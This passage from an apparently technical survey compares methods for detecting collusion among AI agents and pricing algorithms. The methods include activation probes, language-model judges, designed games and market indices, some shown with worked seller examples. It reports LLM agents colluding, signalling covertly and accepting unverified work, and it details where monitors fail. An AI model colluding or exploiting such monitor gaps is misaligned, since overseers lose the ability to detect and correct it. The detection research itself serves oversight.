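| Asymmetry probe | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Sorted concatenation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Activation alignment | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

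On covert signalling, each model's best method scored 0.99 to 1.00. The choice of method hardly mattered for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but only activation alignment worked well for GPT-OSS-20B. An auditor would have had little reason to choose activation alignment beforehand, since it did no better than chance for Qwen3-32B on the other tasks.

Language models that read only the conversation did worse unless they were told what to look for. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every session, honest or not, when it had no information about the threat. With examples from the committee decisions, on which the probes had been trained, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive sessions without a false alarm. With examples of covert signalling, it classified all 40 sessions correctly.

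### From AUROC to a usable alarm

When collusion is rare, a detector with an AUROC near 0.9 can still produce mostly false alarms. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method on the six other task types caught 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one run in a hundred were collusive, only about 28% of alarms would be correct. On covert signalling, activation alignment caught every collusive session without a false alarm, but the test included only 20 honest sessions, so the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

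Colluders are harder to find in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues placed two colluders among eight agents instead of four, the deception split's AUROC on the six task types fell from 0.88 to 0.58, though results on covert signalling stayed near 1. Telling the agents they were being evaluated reduced the deception split's average over all held-out tasks from 0.89 to 0.82.

The probes might detect that an agent has read an instruction to collude, rather than that it is colluding. The colluders' instructions were part of the text that the models had processed when Rose and colleagues recorded their activations. To limit this problem, the researchers varied the wording of the instructions and gave all four agents identical prompts for the final vote. They also checked that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents. That check rules out some artefacts, but not this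 one, because neither half had instructions to collude.

Agents who receive the instructions and refuse them would make a better comparison. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes such agents among its honest groups, along with agents who coordinate honestly in a private channel and agents who openly state a preference. It also tests colluders who have no instructions and instead learned the goal through fine-tuning.

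### Collusion without instructions

Rose and colleagues tested their probes on agents that colluded without being instructed to, in an environment designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds, but a software fault prevents them from sending each other enough information to check the work properly. An agent accepted the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, and an agent mentioned colluding in its written explanations in only two of those rounds.

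As the last column of the table shows, three of the five methods were no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. The results suggest that probes trained on instructed collusion carry over only partly. But Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded. Rose and colleagues also counted a round as collusive even if only one agent accepted unverified work, although their definition requires a group of at least two. The experiment had only two agents, and therefore one possible group, so it does not test whether the methods can find a group whose members are unknown.

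A second experiment imitated part of the Hugging Face incident. The researchers hoped to see agents share solutions on a message board, but only four agents did so in 1,152 runs with four agents each. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, though four cases are far too few to draw conclusions from.

### Designing games to reveal coalitions

An auditor who controls the game can identify coalitions more directly, by offering agents an option that only allies would choose. *Deviate or Not* assumes that every agent belongs to exactly one coalition, which may have only one member, and that the members of a coalition share their rewards. There are about 191 million ways to divide fourteen agents into such coalitions.

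The basic game involves two agents, i and j. Agent j can do nothing, which leaves both with 0, or give up 1 so that i gains 2. The auditor proposes that j do nothing and observes whether it deviates. If j cares only about its own payoff, it has no reason to deviate. If it shares rewards with i, it deviates because the pair gains 2 − 1 = 1.

The auditor can combine many of these games in one round by adding up their payoffs. Agent j then deviates if at least one of the agents it could help is an ally. The algorithm, *simultaneous binary search*, uses this as follows:

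1. Number the agents, and let each one help any agent with a lower number. An agent that does not deviate has the lowest number in its coalition.
2. For every agent that deviates, list all the lower-numbered agents as candidates.
3. In the next round, let each of these agents help only the lower-numbered half of its candidates. If it deviates, keep that half, and otherwise keep the other half.
4. Repeat until each agent has one candidate left, which is the lowest-numbered member of its coalition. Agents with the same candidate belong together.

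Suppose there are eight agents, and agents 2, 5 and 7 form the only coalition. In the first round, 5 and 7 deviate. In the second, 5 deviates when it can help 1 or 2, and 7 deviates when it can help 1, 2 or 3. In the third, neither helps agent 1, so the remaining possible partners are agent 2 for 5, and agents 2 and 3 for 7. In the fourth, 7 helps agent 2, so the auditor has found the coalition.

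The algorithm takes at most log₂ n + 2 rounds for n agents, or five rounds for fourteen agents and eleven for a thousand. No algorithm could do much better with the same observations, because each round gives the auditor at most n yes-or-no answers. *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (2023) studied an earlier version of the problem, in which the auditor learned only whether the proposed actions formed a Nash equilibrium. With that single answer per round, the number of rounds needed is proportional to n log n. An auditor who could see exactly whom each agent chose to help would need only one round.

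Few platforms can invent games freely, so *Deviate or Not* also gives an algorithm for auctions, which sets different minimum prices for different bidders. One coalition member values the item but faces a minimum price too high for buying it to be worthwhile, while another has no use for the item but can get it for free. The two profit if the second gets the item and passes it to the first. The algorithm takes up to (1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1 rounds, where n is the number of bidders and c is the size of the largest coalition. For a thousand bidders and coalitions of two, that is about 34 rounds. But the auditor must be able to set how much the item is worth to each bidder, which would be difficult in a real auction.

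### What shared payoffs leave out

These guarantees apply to perfectly rational agents that do not try to mislead the auditor. If each of fourteen agents gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, the chance of completing even the first round without an error would be about 51%. Repeating the round three times and taking the majority answer would raise that chance to about 91%. *Deviate or Not* leaves noisy answers, changing coalitions and agents that know about the test to future work.

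The assumption of shared payoffs is more restrictive. An agent that values its ally's payoff λ times as much as its own will deviate only if 2λ is greater than 1. The algorithm would have detected the poker colluders, whose λ was 0.9, but it would miss allies with λ = 0.4. The auditor could catch them by raising the benefit from 2 to 10. But an agent that is slightly generous to everyone would then deviate in every round, and the algorithm would put it in a coalition with agent 1. This could be a problem with language models trained to be helpful.

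The test would miss sellers who collude through threats. In the pricing example, two sellers who follow grim trigger keep their prices at 3 because each profits from doing so. Neither would give up 1 in a separate game to earn its rival 2, unless it expected the rival to return the favour. The algorithm would therefore put them in separate coalitions. Conversely, it would correctly group bidding identities that belong to one operator, even if the operator runs them lawfully.

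## The methods compared on the same cases

The detection methods suit different games and need different records, as the table shows. "Simultaneous" means agents choose without seeing each other's current action.

| Method | Type of game | What the auditor must see | Reference or experiment | Output | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of returns | Any game with defined payoffs | Policies, or a simulator that runs them | Reference joint policy | Which agents gained and which lost | Liar's Bar and Cleanup, by Zeng and Rudzicz |
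| Collusion index | Competitive, simultaneous, not zero-sum | Profits, costs and demand | Competitive and monopoly profits | 0 for competition, 1 for full collusion | Simulated markets with Q-learning sellers |
| Coalition advantage | Cooperative, one joint choice after a conversation | All choices, the scoring formula and the coalition's members | Each agent's best available choice | Outsiders' regret minus the coalition's | Language-model teams, by *Colosseum* |
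| Collusion table | Zero-sum, sequential | Complete records, including private cards | Value function that fits honest play | Ranking of pairs | Poker programs, by Mazrooei and colleagues |
| Mutual information | Competitive, simultaneous or sequential | Actions | Honest level of dependence | Bits for each pair | Rock-paper-scissors and poker, by Bonjour and colleagues |
| Correlation of residual bids | Competitive, simultaneous auctions | Bids and public facts | Correlation between honest pairs | Test result for each pair | Language-model bidders and Ethereum, by Xu and colleagues |
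| Forced deviation | Repeated, competitive, simultaneous | Policies, or control of a live agent | Experiment | Size of the rival's reaction | Q-learning sellers, by Calvano and colleagues |
| Regret audit | Competitive, simultaneous pricing | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a range for its cost | Neither | Pass or fail | Q-learning sellers, by Hartline and colleagues |
| Partner-outsider test | Any game with messages between language models | Prompts, and fresh copies of the models | Experiment | Difference between a partner's and an outsider's response | A simulated market, by Denamganaï |
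| Activation probes | Any game between language models | Every agent's activations | Labelled honest and collusive runs | Suspicion score | Committees, card games and other tasks, by Rose and colleagues |
| Clustering of a hit matrix | Competitive shooting games | Who hit whom | Neither | Groups of players | Synthetic players, by Laasonen and Smed |
| Designed games | Agents that share payoffs within coalitions | Responses to payoffs the auditor sets | Experiment | The coalitions | Proofs for rational agents, in *Deviate or Not* |

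Five of these methods can be compared directly on the pricing example: the collusion index, the collusion table, mutual information, forced deviation and the regret audit. Probes and the partner-outsider test don't apply, because the sellers' programs send no messages and needn't be neural networks.

### Three pairs of sellers

Three pairs of sellers choose between prices of 2 and 3. They cannot see each other's prices, and in one round out of ten, no buyer comes.

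- The *retaliating sellers* have no costs. Each charges 3, except after a round in which it sold nothing, when it charges 2.
- The *constant sellers* have no costs and always charge 3.
- The *honest sellers* share a publicly known unit cost, which is 0 or 2.2 with equal probability, independently in each round. They charge 2 when the cost is 0 and 3 when it is 2.2.

The honest sellers' prices are competitive. When the cost is 2.2, charging 2 loses 0.2 on every unit, so a seller does better at 3 whatever its rival charges.

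The table gives the readings for an auditor who knows the costs and can run the sellers' programs. Profits, impacts and regret are per round with a buyer.

| Measure | Retaliating sellers | Constant sellers | Honest sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit of each seller | 1.45 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Collusion index | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total impact, compared with competitive prices | +0.9 | +1 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.469 bits | 0 | 1 bit, or 0 given the cost |
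| Total variation distance after an undercut | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated regret | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 |

### Profits and the collusion table

The retaliating sellers always charge the same price as each other, so they miss a sale only when no buyer comes, which happens in a tenth of rounds. They charge 2 after those rounds and 3 after all others. Their average profit is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.45. Nash profit is 1 and monopoly profit is 1.5, so their index is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The constant sellers earn the monopoly profit, so their index is 1. The honest sellers earn 1 when the cost is 0 and 0.4 when it is 2.2. Their average of 0.7 equals their Nash profit, so their index is 0.

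Both sellers in each pair earn the same profit, but the index can hide an unequal split. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) therefore also reports each seller's *profit gain*, which applies the same formula to that seller's own profit. For the earlier sellers who earned 1.75 and 0.75, the gains are 1.5 and −0.5.

With the buyer as a third player and a reference price of 2, the constant sellers' total impact is +1, as calculated earlier. The retaliating sellers take the same amount from the buyer in 90% of rounds, so their total impact is +0.9. The honest sellers have no impact if the reference price follows the cost, but if it is always 2, their total impact is +0.5 because they charge 3 half the time.

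The split between the sellers depends on whose choice the auditor enters first. For the constant sellers, the choice entered second gets credit for the whole +1. The minimum impact score, which uses the smaller contribution, is then 0 even though both sellers behave identically. Averaging over both orders fixes this by giving each seller a contribution of 0.5.

### Dependence

Since the prices in each pair always match, the mutual information equals the uncertainty in one seller's price. For the retaliating sellers, this is

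−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

The constant sellers' price never varies, so their prices share no information. The honest sellers' price is equally likely to be either of two values, so their prices share 1 bit of information, the most possible with two prices. Once the cost is known, the honest sellers' price is certain, so the dependence between their prices disappears.

But the retaliating sellers' dependence disappears in the same way if the auditor conditions on whether a buyer came in the previous round. The auditor can't distinguish a missing buyer from a rise in costs by this calculation alone, and has to add the economic argument that a competing seller has reason to charge more when its costs rise, while one with no costs would charge 2 whether or not a buyer came in the previous round.

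### Reactions to an undercut

If the auditor makes one retaliating seller charge 2 while the other charges 3, the other sells nothing and is certain to charge 2 in the next round. Without the undercut, it would charge 2 with probability 0.1. The total variation distance between these two price distributions is therefore 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The constant and honest sellers ignore their rivals' past actions, so their distance is 0.

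An auditor who estimates the same measure from a log can suspect the honest sellers and clear the retaliating ones. The retaliating sellers never undercut each other in normal play. Whether both have just charged 2 or both have just charged 3, each charges 2 next time with probability 0.1, so the auditor estimates a distance of 0. If the honest sellers' cost stays the same from one round to the next 90% of the time, each charges 2 with probability 0.9 after a rival's price of 2 and with probability 0.1 after a price of 3. The auditor then estimates a distance of 0.8, even though neither honest seller would react to an undercut.

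A strong reaction also doesn't mean that the threat of punishment deters undercutting. As with visible prices, one round of punishment is too short. A retaliating seller who undercuts gains 0.5 and loses only 0.45 in the next round if it charges 2 again. So the retaliating sellers' policies are not an equilibrium, though they still illustrate the readings.

A forced-deviation test could easily miss this. If the auditor forces an undercut and then returns control to the seller's own policy, the seller goes back to 3 after its sale, just as its rival drops to 2. The two then undercut each other in turn until a round without a buyer brings their prices back together. With δ at 0.9, the undercutter's return, in the same units, is about 12.5, compared with 14.55 if it had never undercut. The auditor would conclude that undercutting is unprofitable, but a seller that charges 2 for one extra round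 gets 14.65. To test whether a threat deters undercutting, the auditor has to find the seller's best way to continue after the undercut.

### Regret

When both retaliating sellers charge 3, each could have earned 2 instead of 1.5. When both charge 2, neither could have earned more. They both charge 3 in 90% of rounds, so their average regret is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 per round. The constant sellers could have earned 0.5 more in every round, so their regret is 0.5. The honest sellers' regret is zero when calculated from their true costs.

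If the auditor wrongly assumes that the honest sellers have no costs, they appear to miss 0.5 in profit in half the rounds, so their regret is 0.25. Allowing for a range of costs, as Hartline and colleagues do, avoids this false alarm, but a range that includes a fixed cost between 1 and 2 also clears the other two pairs. At such a cost, undercutting a rival who charges 3 does not increase profit and matching a price of 2 causes no loss, so all three pairs have zero regret.

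### Disagreements that more data would settle

Without the costs, the forced deviation still gives 0, but every other measure makes the honest sellers look suspicious. Their apparent profit is 1.25, which gives an index of 0.5. Their total impact is +0.5, their mutual information is 1 bit and their regret is 0.25.

Combining the measures doesn't help. Suppose two sellers with no costs secretly share a random schedule under which both charge 3 in half the rounds and 2 in the others. Their index is 0.5, their total impact +0.5, their mutual information 1 bit, their reaction to an undercut 0 and their regret 0.25. The honest sellers have the same readings when the auditor doesn't know their costs. To tell the pairs apart, the auditor has to learn the costs or find the schedule.

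The agreement between the index, the total impact and the regret in this example is also misleading. All three give a false alarm because of the same mistake about costs, so together they provide no more evidence than any one of them alone.

Sometimes the missing evidence has to come from an experiment instead. If prices were visible, only forcing a seller to undercut would distinguish the constant sellers from two grim-trigger sellers, because all other measurements would be the same for both.

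### Disagreements about what counts as collusion

More data would not settle the disagreement over the constant sellers, because all of the readings are correct. Whether the pair is colluding depends on whether the definition of collusion requires a threat.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* contains both answers. Its general description of collusion covers the constant sellers, but its formal definition excludes them because it also requires a penal code with real punishments. The formal definition excludes the retaliating sellers too, because their punishment is too weak to form an equilibrium. Sivachandran and Paleja recognise that two sellers could settle at the monopoly price without reacting to each other, which would make the penalty on reactions zero. Partly for this reason, they add invented experiences of unpunished undercutting.

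Measures of what agents do can also disagree with measures of what their policies would do in other circumstances. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) examines graphs of how two pricing policies move play from one state to the next. One test formed 500 new pairs of Q-learning sellers from separate training runs. Their average collusion index was only 0.14, so most played fairly competitively. But their graphs still contained large bottlenecks (states that many paths pass through) inherited from the collusive policies. Across these pairs, the size of the largest bottleneck had almost no correlation with the index (+0.06).

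An auditor deciding whether customers paid too much should use the index. An auditor deciding whether a program is safe to deploy may also care how it would behave with a different rival. Hartline and colleagues state that their audit judges one run of a program, not the program itself, so the same program could pass with one rival and fail with another.

### Published head-to-head tests

No published test appears to compare all the main methods on the same records of play. The closest comparisons each cover only some of them.

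Xu and colleagues compared tests of one bidder's record with tests of two bidders' records together, using collusion designed to leave each bidder's own behaviour unchanged. In these auctions, the seller receives the highest bid. If two bidders independently choose bids uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest bid averages 2/3. If they always match each other's bids, it averages 1/2, although each bidder's own bids are still uniform.

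The simulation had eight bidders, two of whom coordinated. Six statistics computed from a single bidder's record had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 with up to 10,000 rounds. With 20,000 rounds and perfect coordination, a test combining these statistics raised an alarm in 2% of trials, below the 5% allowed for false alarms. The pairwise test detected the coordination in every trial on the same data.

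The experiment was bound to favour the pairwise test, because the researchers had removed everything that a test of one bidder could find. The constant sellers are the opposite extreme, since the harm can be detected from the price level but not by testing for dependence. The result also depends on the bidders coordinating afresh in each round. When Xu and colleagues made the shared signal persist, each bidder's own bids became correlated over time, which a test of one bidder can detect.

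*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* has the most thorough comparison for language models. Committees of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. The comparison covers 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 runs without it. In some of the latter, agents were told to collude and refused. The table shows results before the vote.

| Monitor | Attempts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | AUROC |
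|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the committee decisions of Rose and colleagues | 7% | 0.76 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 18% | 0.72 |
| Language-model judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe trained with refusers among the honest examples | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents who chose freely whether to collude | 45% | 0.91 |

Collusion was much harder to detect before the vote than after it. The judges' AUROC was 0.67 before the vote, compared with 0.97 after it. A rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 for successful collusion without examining the discussion, but it can't be applied until votes are cast.

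The 86% overstates how well that probe detects collusion, because it mostly detects the instruction. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59% of runs in which agents had the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the colluders' option. The probe trained on free choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the same removal. All the agents in its training data received the same prompt, so it could not succeed by recognising the instruction.

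Probes also distinguished honest agents from agents that had learned to collude through fine-tuning, without any instruction to do so, with an AUROC of 0.995. This is good evidence that probes can detect more than an instruction to collude, although they may have picked up some other trace of the fine-tuning.

### Combinations that cover each other's failures

A test of price levels and a test of dependence complement each other. Suppose that competing sellers' prices would be independent once the auditor accounts for public information. If each seller's prices then have their competitive distribution and all the sellers' prices are jointly independent, the combination of prices in any round also has its competitive distribution, which leaves nothing for collusion to change within a round. The auditor must test joint independence because three agents can coordinate while every pair looks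 independent. Real markets may also violate the assumption that competitors' prices are independent. On Ethereum, honest bidders' bids were so dependent that the pairwise test is much less useful.

A measure of harm also works well when combined with a forced deviation. The index or a regret audit can flag both the constant sellers and two grim-trigger sellers, and the forced deviation then shows whether a threat is involved. The forced deviation alone is a poor first screen because the constant sellers would pass it.

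Detecting market division requires a different combination of methods. The two sellers who agreed to serve separate towns had no regret. Each earned 5, but would have earned 3 on average if both had chosen towns at random, so comparing their returns with that average would reveal the gain. But serving separate towns is also an equilibrium that honest sellers might reach without an agreement, so the auditor would also need evidence of an agreement, such as messages.

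When there are many agents, an auditor can rank pairs from the log and then run a more demanding test on the highest-ranked ones. Testing four pairs instead of 91 lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 3.26 to 2.24 standard errors, so the auditor needs only a little over half as much data per pair for the same chance of detection. The second test must use new data, because some pairs ranked high partly by chance. It should also rely on different assumptions, because a test that uses the same mistaken costs will tend to repeat the false alarms.

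For language models, probes can find collusion attempts that never appear in the public discussion. In 57% of the attempts in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. The probe trained with refusers still caught 77% of these, while a classifier given every agent's public position in each round caught only 5% of all attempts. Records of the agents' actions can make up for the probe's main weakness by showing whether an agent that received an instruction acted on it. These records are less useful to an auditor who wants to intervene before the vote, because the agents may not have acted yet.
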